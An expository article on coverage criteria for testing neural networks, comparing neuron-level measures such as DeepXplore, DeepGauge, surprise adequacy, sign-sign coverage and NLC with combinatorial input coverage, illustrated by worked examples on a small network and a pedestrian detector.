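# Combining neuron coverage and input coverage in the testing of neural networks

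## Coverage in software testing and in neural networks

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have long used it to judge whether they have tested a program thoroughly. Since 2017, researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, the trained models used in image recognition and driver assistance. Some count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Others ignore the network's internals and count how many combinations of input features, such as rain at night, the tests include.

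### Why testers measure coverage

A test suite is a set of inputs on which a tester runs a system, comparing its outputs with the expected ones. A wrong output is called a failure, and the defect that causes it is called a fault. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody supplies an input that triggers it. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a program whose faulty line runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who tries low pressure with low volume and high pressure with high volume will miss the fault.

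Testing every path through a program and every combination of inputs would be conclusive, but there are too many to try. Each "if" statement gives the program two ways to continue, so a sequence of *n* such statements allows 2ⁿ paths. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a program with 270 of them may have more paths than the universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), and a loop can make the number infinite. The number of input combinations also grows exponentially, and ten inputs with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations.

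The tester therefore has to choose which tests to run and needs a way to judge the choice. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists things a test suite must exercise, so that the tester can count the share exercised. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) adopts a textbook definition that requires the rule to describe its requirements completely and unambiguously. The simplest criterion is statement coverage, or line coverage, which lists every statement in the program and measures the percentage that ran at least once. Branch coverage lists the two outcomes of every decision. Either criterion works in the pressure example, because running every line requires a test that combines low pressure with high volume.

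A high coverage score is still weak evidence that a program is correct. Kuhn and colleagues treat statement coverage as little more than a sanity check, since a low score shows that the test suite is probably inadequate, but 100% leaves plenty of room for faults. A line may work on one input and fail on another. Testers also need to know the correct output for each test, which coverage does not provide.

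*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on neural networks, found that researchers use coverage not only as a final score but also to guide programs that generate new tests, and to choose which inputs from a large unlabelled set are worth paying a person to label. Both of these additional uses rest on the assumption that exercising more of the model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up.

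### Why line coverage fails for neural networks

A neural network consists of simple computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. A common choice for the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

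activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of zero has an activation of 1 when its inputs are 3 and 1. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −5, so the activation is 0. The activations of each layer become the inputs of the next, until the last layer produces the answer.

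Training, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) contrasts code that people build deductively with behaviour that a system infers from data. A fault may therefore lie in the training data even when every line of the program is correct.

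The program that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. For every input, it multiplies, adds, applies the ReLU and moves on to the next layer, so it runs the same lines of code for a photograph of an empty street as for one of a child running out in the rain. Branch coverage has the same problem, because although a ReLU does contain a kind of branch, depending on whether its input is positive, the same code serves thousands of neurons, and almost any image will send some of them each way. The two photographs differ in which neurons respond and how strongly, which line and branch coverage don't measure.

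In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured both line coverage and neuron coverage in 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. They ran each network on ten inputs drawn at random from its test data. Neuron coverage, a measure they invented, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test. Line coverage was 100% for all 15 networks. With activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the highest neuron coverage was 33.1%, and one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3%.

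The experiment shows that line coverage is an inadequate measure for testing neural networks. Its support for neuron coverage is much weaker, because any quantity that stays low after ten inputs would have looked just as good in the comparison.

Neuron coverage was the first member of the family of white-box criteria, which measure coverage on the inside of the network: its neurons, its layers or the links between them. Later members count finer things than whether a neuron crossed a threshold. Black-box input coverage needs no access to the inside. The tester describes the inputs by their features and counts which combinations of features the suite contains. (Guo and colleagues also find criteria that cover a model's outputs.)

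A hypothetical case in *DeepXplore* shows how neuron coverage and input coverage can lead to the same test. Suppose a network sorts pictures into faces and cars, and has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary photographs seldom activate both. If the network mistakes a clown's red-nosed face for a car, random testing is unlikely to reveal the error, because few pictures show clowns. *DeepXplore* uses this case to argue for tests that reach unusual states of the network. But a tester who had listed nose colour as something that varies between faces would have arrived at the same test without looking inside the network.

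### Factors, levels and covering arrays

Suppose a car maker wants to test a pedestrian detector, a network that receives a camera image and reports whether somebody is in the road. The maker's engineers think four features of the scene matter. In the language of combinatorial testing each feature is a factor, and the values it can take are its levels:

- time of day: day, dusk, night
- weather: clear, rain, snow, fog
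- distance: near, medium, far
- clothing: ordinary, high-visibility

Distance is continuous, so engineers must choose ranges to serve as its levels before they can measure coverage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out the safety argument for an experimental pedestrian braking system, divides distance at 25 and 50 metres.

The four factors give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations. A test suite with one image for each combination would be exhaustive only at this level of description, since many different images fit "night, snow, far, ordinary clothing". Seventy-two is manageable, but the number grows quickly as factors are added. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch, models a real scene of this kind, in which a child crosses in front of a car at a junction. Its ten factors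 give 11,520 combinations. A single rule, that a wet or icy street always reflects, reduces the number to 9,216.

Combinatorial testing replaces full combinations with small ones. For a chosen number *t*, it looks at every set of *t* factors and every way of assigning levels to them. The *t*-way coverage of a test suite is then

*t*-way coverage = (combinations of *t* levels that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all combinations of *t* levels)

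where, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it, the bottom line leaves out combinations that the tester has ruled out as impossible. With *t* = 2 the combinations are pairs. The pedestrian detector has 12 pairs of time and weather, 9 of time and distance, 6 of time and clothing, 12 of weather and distance, 8 of weather and clothing, and 6 of distance and clothing, which makes 53. One test contains six of them at once, so a suite consisting of a single image already has a 2-way coverage of 6/53, or 11%.

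A covering array is a small set of tests that contains every *t*-way combination at least once. For the detector, 12 tests are enough. Each cell of the table is one test, and gives the distance and the clothing for that weather and time of day:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | near, high-visibility | medium, ordinary | far, ordinary |
| Rain | medium, ordinary | far, high-visibility | near, high-visibility |
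| Snow | far, ordinary | near, ordinary | medium, high-visibility |
| Fog | near, ordinary | medium, high-visibility | far, high-visibility |

At least 12 tests are needed, because weather and time of day alone make 12 pairs and each test covers only one of them. In general, a covering array of strength *t* needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of levels, here 4 × 3. This bound can be used to check published figures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists six factors, including pedestrian appearance with six levels and crossing angle with five, and reports that 25 scenarios cover all pairs. Appearance and angle alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can be enough only if some of those pairs are excluded.

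The savings become large as the number of factors increases. For the Bosch junction, a standard tool needed 21 tests to cover all 321 possible pairs. Gladisch and colleagues found that 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and that covering every pair typically took around 100 random tests. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the size of a covering array grows logarithmically with the number of factors but steeply with *t* and the number of levels.

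Testing every pair is often not enough. The 12 tests in the table cover every pair but only 48 of the 102 possible triples, and a detector that fails only on distant pedestrians in snow at night would pass all 12. The case for small *t* is empirical. In one NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues report, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, tests of all pairs would have caught 93%, and tests of all triples 98%. Across the systems they studied, no failure needed more than six factors. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's faults, or more. This evidence comes from conventional software, and a trained network may not follow the same pattern.

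Real pedestrian detectors do show failures that depend on a pair of conditions. In 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA drove four cars with automatic braking at a robotic pedestrian, by day and by night, with the robot dressed in ordinary clothes or the high-visibility clothing of roadside crews. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that the effect of the high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A test suite that included such clothing only in daytime scenes could not have found the night-time failures.

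The percentage of combinatorial coverage depends on the measure used. Kuhn and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a set of factors as covered only when the suite contains all combinations of their values. In their example of four tests on four two-valued factors, the suite contains 19 of the 24 pairs of values, or 79%, but it contains all four combinations for only two of the six pairs of factors, or 33%.

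### What any coverage criterion has to satisfy

Neuron coverage counts neurons and input coverage counts pairs of levels, but both must meet three requirements that Kim and colleagues set for any coverage criterion. First, adding tests must never lower the score. A thirteenth image cannot remove a pair that the first 12 contained. Second, the order of the tests must not matter. The table covers 53 pairs whether the engineers begin with the fog or with the clear weather. Third, the score must have a known maximum, so that the tester knows when to stop. In this example, the tester can stop once all 53 pairs are covered.

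A reasonable-looking measure can fail all of these demands, obvious as they sound. Suppose a tester scores a suite by the variance of one neuron's activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 score 100. Adding two more, at +5 and −5, lowers the score to 62.5, although no test was removed. The tester might fix this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four score 62.5 if the small activations come first and 100 if the large ones do. Variance also has no maximum, so no score can show that testing is complete. Kim and colleagues use this example to criticize a white-box criterion from 2023 that builds on such variances. They grant that a continuous measure with the right properties may be possible. Criteria that count the items covered on a finite list have these properties automatically, but somebody has to choose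 a threshold or a set of ranges.

Neuron coverage and *t*-way coverage both measure how much of a finite list of items a test suite has covered, which raises the question of whether they could form a single paradigm for testing neural networks. Researchers have given, or their work supports, five different answers. The first is to cover the network's structure and treat that as the measure of a thorough test. The second is to cover the inputs and ignore the network's internals. The third is to use both measures but keep them separate, as testers of conventional software do. The fourth is to write them as one combinatorial definition, with neurons taking the place of factors. The fifth is to give up coverage as a target, on the ground that a high score does not predict which test suites find failures.

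## Covering the network's neurons and layers

A test can reveal a faulty line of code only if it runs that line. Pei and colleagues argue that the same is true of the rules a neural network has learned. If training has taught a group of neurons a wrong rule, the error can appear only when an input activates those neurons. A test suite that leaves them inactive cannot reveal the error, however many images it contains.

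The usual way to test a network is to measure its accuracy on labelled examples outside its training data. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) argue that accuracy may be high only because the examples are easy. They expect inputs that put the network into different internal states to come from different parts of the input space. A test suite that reaches many states should then expose more kinds of error than one of the same size that reaches only a few.

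With white-box coverage, the tester also doesn't need to know in advance which features of the input matter. A pedestrian detector may have learned to rely on something its engineers never considered, such as the sheen of a wet umbrella. No list of weather conditions and distances will include that feature, but the neurons that respond to it are still among those the tests have to cover.

The value of neuron coverage depends on how closely neurons correspond to what a network has learned. Pei and colleagues tested this on a small network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits. A typical digit activated about 84 of them. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Activations therefore track what is in the picture, but different digits still shared more than half of their active neurons, so a neuron is much less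 specific than a line of code that runs only in one situation.

### DeepXplore

Neuron coverage first appeared in 2017 as part of DeepXplore, a program that searches for inputs on which networks make mistakes. DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, because it detects mistakes by comparing their outputs instead of asking a person to check them. If one driving network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

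The search starts from an ordinary image that all the networks label alike. DeepXplore picks one of the networks at random, along with a neuron that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

(the other networks' confidence in the original label) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the activation of the idle neuron)

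where the tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three aims. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but it holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights, whereas DeepXplore holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The search succeeds when the chosen network disagrees with the rest. To keep the images realistic, the tester can restrict the changes, for example to making the whole picture lighter or darker. DeepXplore found a road scene in which a steering network correctly turned left, and a slightly darker version in which the same network turned right, into the guard rail.

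The third term of the sum serves to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above the threshold. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to do so, which contradicts the surrounding text.)

Much of their evidence for neuron coverage comes from comparing it with line coverage on ten random inputs. For most of the networks, a single input ran every line of code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Larger test sets activated more. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that recognize digits. A test set of PDF files activated every neuron in the networks that detect malicious files.

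Pei and colleagues also tested whether targeting idle neurons improves the search. In three runs, each starting from 2,000 digits, they compared DeepXplore with and without the third term. With the term included, neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, and the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The generated images also differed more from the originals. In one run, the average difference, summed over all pixels, rose from 237.9 to 283.3. Pei and colleagues interpret this as a gain in diversity, but the figure only compares each new image with its own starting point, so it doesn't show that the search exposed more kinds of fault.

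### Scoring a small network

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a few training images can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. Researchers have proposed many stricter criteria, which are easiest to compare on one small network. The following one comes from a worked example by Sun and colleagues. Its input is a pair of numbers, x and y, and it has two layers of three neurons:

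- a₁ = max(0, 4x + y)
- a₂ = max(0, −2y)
- a₃ = max(0, −x + y)
- b₁ = max(0, 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃)
- b₂ = max(0, 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃)
- b₃ = max(0, −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃)

Three of their inputs can serve as a test suite, with these activations:

| | x, y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Test 3 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

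Neuron coverage in the first layer is 100% with a threshold of 0.25, since each neuron exceeds that value in some test. With the same tests, coverage drops to 67% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 33% with a threshold of 1, so a neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) gives a general definition of such criteria based on two choices. The first is how to divide the network into units, which can be single neurons, groups within a layer or groups that span layers. The second is the rule that turns a unit's activations over the test suite into a number. Coverage is the sum of these numbers, usually divided by the number of units. In neuron coverage, each unit is one neuron, and the rule gives 1 if the neuron's highest activation reaches the threshold and 0 if not. DeepCT counts combinations of neurons within a layer.

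### Ranges, boundaries and the most active neurons

Neuron coverage treats an activation of 0.6 and one of 6 alike if both exceed the threshold. Ma and colleagues wanted to know how much of each neuron's range the tests had used. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. They then divide each range into *k* equal sections:

*k*-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches) ÷ (*k* × number of neurons)

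Suppose the activations of a₁, a₂ and a₃ all ran from 0 to 1.5 on the training data, and *k* is 3. The sections are then 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.5. The tests reach two sections for a₁ and only the lowest one for each of a₂ and a₃, so they cover four of the nine sections, or 44%.

Test 2 pushes a₂ to 2, which is above anything in the training data. It earns no credit for this under *k*-multisection coverage, so Ma and colleagues defined two further criteria for such extremes. They call the values above and below a neuron's training range its corner-case regions:

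neuron boundary coverage = (upper and lower regions that at least one test reaches) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

strong neuron activation coverage = (upper regions that at least one test reaches) ÷ (number of neurons)

The example layer scores one out of six, or 17%, for boundary coverage and one out of three for strong activation. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no test can make these neurons output less than their training minimum of zero. Boundary coverage in this layer therefore cannot exceed 50%.

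Two more criteria from *DeepGauge* compare the neurons in a layer with one another. Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test. With *k* = 1, the most active neuron in the first layer is a₁ in tests 1 and 3 and a₂ in test 2, so the layer's coverage is 67%. Top-*k* neuron patterns are the number of different sequences of most active neurons from layer to layer. Tests 1 and 3 have the same most active neuron in the first layer, but in the second layer it is b₂ in test 1 and b₃ in test 3, so the three tests produce three patterns.

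Ma and colleagues measured their criteria on five image networks, first with ordinary test images and then with an equal number of adversarial examples added. Adversarial examples are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network mislabel them. Coverage rose in most cases. In one digit network with 148 neurons, adding images made with a common attack raised *k*-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. Since the added images exposed errors, Ma and colleagues infer that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the additions also doubled the number of tests, and adding tests never lowers these scores. A fair comparison would also have measured coverage with 10,000 more ordinary digit images added in place of the adversarial ones.

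The size of the test suite also affects how to interpret the scores. Each test covers at most one section of each neuron's range, so 5,000 photographs can cover at most half of the sections when *k* is 10,000. Ma and colleagues report 22.8% coverage for 5,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, a network with 94,059 neurons, which is a little under half of the possible maximum. The same photographs produced 4,999 top-*k* patterns whether *k* was 1, 2 or 3, so the pattern count mostly reflects the number of photographs.

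### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that counting neurons conveys little about any single test. One picture may activate more neurons than another without being a better test, and boundary coverage gives the same credit for an activation just outside the training range as for one far beyond it. They propose measuring how unfamiliar each test is by comparing its activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, with the traces of the training data.

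They offer two measures of surprise. The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so that rare traces score high. The distance version is for classification only:

surprise = (distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace with the same label) ÷ (distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label)

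The labels here are the ones the network assigns. Suppose the example network labels tests 1 and 3 "pedestrian" and test 2 "empty road", and the nearest training traces in the first layer are (0.5, 0, 0.1) for "pedestrian" and (0.5, 1, 0) for "empty road", which are about 1 apart. Test 1 is 0.14 from the nearest trace with its label, test 3 is 0.5 away and test 2 is 1.12 away, so their surprises are roughly 0.14, 0.50 and 1.11.

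To turn surprise into coverage, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the range from zero to an upper limit into equal buckets and measure the share of buckets that the suite reaches. With a limit of 2 and five buckets, the three tests fall into the first, second and third, so surprise coverage is 60%. The limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and because very surprising inputs may be irrelevant. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would score high on surprise for a network that classifies animals, but it would not be a useful test of that network.

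Surprise coverage is thus a different kind of measure from a count of neurons, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) lists surprise adequacy among the non-structural proposals. One image can reach a section of every neuron's range, but only one surprise bucket. Kim, Feldt and Yoo showed that surprise can separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. Their best detectors scored 100% on MNIST and 94.53% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. These results are good evidence that adversarial images produce unusual activation traces, but weaker evidence that a test suite which fills every bucket has tested the network thoroughly.

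TensorFuzz also compares whole traces, but without using labels. According to Guo and colleagues, it starts a new cluster when a trace is further than a set distance from the existing clusters, and counts the clusters. With a distance of 1, tests 1 and 3 share a cluster and the suite has two clusters. With a distance of 0.5, it has three.

### Links between neurons

A test suite can activate every neuron without showing that any of them influences the next layer. Sun and colleagues tried to address this by borrowing from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which guidance for avionics software calls for in the most critical applications. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

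Take a rule that a car brakes if a pedestrian or another vehicle is ahead and the car is moving. Four tests are enough for MC/DC, although the three conditions have eight combinations:

- pedestrian, no vehicle, moving: brake
- no pedestrian, no vehicle, moving: do not brake
- no pedestrian, vehicle, moving: brake
- no pedestrian, vehicle, standing: do not brake

The first two tests differ only in the pedestrian, the second and third only in the vehicle, and the last two only in whether the car is moving. The decision changes within each pair.

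For a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron switches between active and inactive, every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and the later neuron switches as well. Since what matters is whether each neuron's sum is positive or negative before the ReLU, they call this sign-sign coverage:

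sign-sign coverage = (pairs of neurons that some two tests cover) ÷ (all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers)

Between tests 1 and 2 in the example, the sum in a₁ goes from 0.4 to −1, so a₁ switches off. The sum in a₂ goes from 0 to 2, but a₂ doesn't switch, because Sun and colleagues treat a sum of exactly zero as active. The sum in a₃ goes from −0.1 to −1, so a₃ stays inactive. In the second layer, b₁ goes from 0.8 to −14 and b₃ from −0.4 to 8, so the two tests cover the pairs a₁–b₁ and a₁–b₃. Test 3 adds no coverage, because more than one first-layer neuron changes state between it and either of the other tests. Sign-sign coverage is therefore two out of nine pairs, or 22%, even though every neuron in both layers exceeds 0.25 in some test.

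Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage guarantees that every neuron has been active at least once, since a neuron cannot switch between two tests without being active in one of them. A test set can reach full neuron coverage without showing which neurons affect which.

A later neuron can also switch even when no neuron before it does. Changing the input from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1) leaves every first-layer neuron in the same state but changes the sum in b₃ from 8 to −0.5. Sun and colleagues add three variants for such cases, in which a large change in a neuron's value can count in place of a switch.

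They generated tests for ten small digit networks and reached sign-sign coverage of between 86.7% and 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, which they present as evidence that the criterion finds bugs. But the search that produced the pairs was also designed to keep the two images as alike as possible, which favours adversarial examples whatever the coverage criterion. Sign-sign coverage is also difficult to compute for larger networks. The number of neuron pairs depends on the product of the widths of adjacent layers, so even a network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 2,860 pairs between them. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because they found it infeasible to compute for modern networks.

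Other criteria consider how neurons influence decisions or one another across more of the network. Neuron path coverage identifies the neurons in each layer that contribute most to a decision and joins them into paths. It has two versions, according to Guo and colleagues. One measures the share of distinct paths that a test suite exercises, and the other measures how thoroughly the tests explore the activations along each path. Causal coverage uses statistical tests of independence to find which neurons affect one another, according to a 2026 review by Kim and colleagues.

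### NeuraL Coverage

Yuan and colleagues measure coverage by layer instead of by individual neuron, because a neuron below the threshold still influences the network's answer and neurons in the same layer work together. If two neurons that used to rise together began to move in opposite directions, the network would be behaving differently, but a criterion that considers each neuron's range separately might not detect the change. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations vary and how they vary together. They designed it to meet eight requirements, one of which is that the tester should not have to choose a threshold or a number of sections.

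NLC builds on two standard statistics. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average of the product of their distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of *m* neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons *i* and *j*|

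where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. In the example network, the three tests give about 0.22 for the first layer and 9.11 for the second, so NLC is 9.33.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC is higher for more varied test suites, using a network that judges whether film reviews are favourable. They compared 17,500 real reviews with an equal number of dummy reviews, made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews, and with a dummy set ten times as large. NLC was 1,280 for the real reviews, 11 for the smaller dummy set and 133 for the larger one. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 was lowest for the real reviews.

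Kim and colleagues doubt that such an ordering can serve as a standard, because inputs that look repetitive to a person may produce varied activations. In their experiment with images, noisy copies of 100 well-chosen pictures produced most of the spread of activations found in the full test set. The result for film reviews is still striking, but it shows agreement with a particular idea of diversity.

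Their main criticism is that the formula uses variance, which can fall as tests are added, as it did from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example of a single neuron. Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and let the score change only when new tests raise it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests.

To find out how much the order matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10 the lowest NLC score was up to 4.22% below the highest, and on ImageNet the gap was as large as 10.42%. An error of that size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar suites, but it could not overturn the result for the film reviews, where the scores differed by a factor of more than nine.

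Summing over the layers also lets one layer dominate the score. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined. In the example network, the second layer supplies 98% because its weights are larger and its activations spread over a wider range. A suite could therefore explore the earlier layers much more thoroughly with little change in its score. Yuan and colleagues intended NLC to reflect all the layers, so this imbalance is a problem even if deep layers represent the most meaningful features. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, though one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

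Adding up the absolute covariances within a layer discards the pattern that NLC was designed to capture. Kim and colleagues give the example of three neurons that each have a variance of 4. In one case, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third are related, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the entries in the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases.

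They propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the table of covariances, which measures the volume the activations fill. The determinant is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They concede that it takes longer to compute and would leave the more basic problems unsolved. Another practical weakness is that a single neuron whose activation never changes makes the determinant zero, regardless of the other neurons' activations.

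### Criteria for language models

Researchers developed most of these criteria on image networks, and the criteria's computing demands matter more for language models. Ren and colleagues therefore restrict their 2026 study to criteria computable in polynomial time. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rule out *k*-multisection and boundary coverage for language models because both require recording every neuron's range over the full training data. They also argue that most neurons are unrelated to the behaviour a safety tester cares about. Any change of wording alters some activations, so a suite of harmless questions can raise neuron coverage without testing whether a model refuses harmful requests.

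RACC counts concepts instead of neurons. Wei and colleagues run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and record the activations in one layer. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which these activations vary most, and each direction serves as a safety concept. To score a new prompt *p* on concept *j*, they compute

*fⱼ*(*p*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*p*) − *μ*)

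where *h*(*p*) is the list of activations that the prompt produces, *μ* is its average over the initial prompts and *vⱼ* is the direction of the concept. Some of their six criteria measure how well a suite covers single concepts, and others how well it covers combinations of them. In their experiments, prompts that tricked the model into harmful answers raised the score, while rewordings and harmless prompts had little effect.

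This makes white-box coverage practical for a large model, but it requires the tester to decide beforehand what matters, which white-box coverage otherwise avoids. The concepts come from the initial prompts, much as an engineer lists weather conditions and distances for a pedestrian detector, so a kind of harm that nobody thought to include may have no direction of its own.

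## Covering combinations of input features

If a tester already has to list the input features that matter, that list can serve by itself as a basis for coverage. Measuring black-box input coverage does not require running the network.

A test suite's input coverage stays the same when the network changes, which is a practical advantage while the network is still in development. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that developers may retrain a network hundreds of times while tuning its settings, and any retraining can change its white-box scores. They compare a network of sigmoid neurons with one of tanh neurons. A sigmoid neuron always outputs a number between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of zero a single input gives nearly full neuron coverage. A tanh neuron outputs a number between −1 and 1, so the same input gives a much lower score,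 even if the two networks are equally accurate.

Byun and colleagues also object to the amount of storage that white-box coverage requires. They estimate that recording a single test takes 11.9 megabytes for a network with 100 million parameters. Their estimate is based on one bit per parameter, but neuron coverage needs only one bit per neuron, which would be about 12 kilobytes for the 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50. The objection is stronger for *k*-multisection coverage, which needs a bit for every section of every neuron's range.

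Some testers have no access to a model's neurons. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of governments, which often buy models without acquiring the rights to their inner workings. Even a tester with full access may not know what to do about an idle neuron, but a camera crew can film a missing combination of input features such as "snow, night, far".

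Combination coverage depends on having the right factors. A tester can name them, as the Bosch engineers did for their junction, or train a model to find them in the data.

### Comparing test sets with training sets

Combinatorial coverage can measure any set of data, including the set that trained the network. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate this with four animals:

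| | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three factors with two levels each have 12 pairs of levels, and 10 of them appear in the table, so the 2-way coverage is 83%. The missing pairs are an animal with hair that does not bear live young, such as a platypus, and an ocean animal that does not bear live young, such as a tuna.

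For a trained network, a more useful question may be whether the tests contain combinations that the training data lacked. In 2021 Lanus and Freeman, together with Kuhn and Kacker, introduced a measure for this, set difference combinatorial coverage. For two sets of data A and B,

set difference coverage of A against B = (*t*-way combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (*t*-way combinations in A)

Suppose the four animals are the training set, and the test set consists of an otter and a tuna. The test set has six pairs, and only one, the ocean animal without live birth, is missing from the training set, so the set difference is 1/6, or 17%. In the other direction, five of the ten training pairs are missing from the test set, so the set difference is 50%. The tester does not have to decide which combinations are possible, because the measure includes only those found in real inputs.

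Lanus and Freeman report a case in which the measure matched how well networks performed in a new region. A network trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while one trained on the northern images did equally well on both. The northern images contained 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images contained of the northern pairs. This is consistent with missing combinations causing errors, but a single pair of regions cannot rule out that other differences between the two sets of images caused the result.

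### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested set difference coverage more systematically on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits they had turned by 15 to 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors:

- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit is one that contains a closed loop (0, 6, 8 or 9)
- the average pixel value, in four bands
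- the image's region in the latent space of an autoencoder, out of 25 regions

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Those numbers are the image's coordinates in the latent space, where similar images tend to lie close together. Cody and colleagues reduced this space to two dimensions and laid a five-by-five grid over it.

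With four factors, each image contains six pairs. The last two columns of the table separate the images whose six pairs all occur among the upright digits from those with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, no new pair | Accuracy, some new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
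| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

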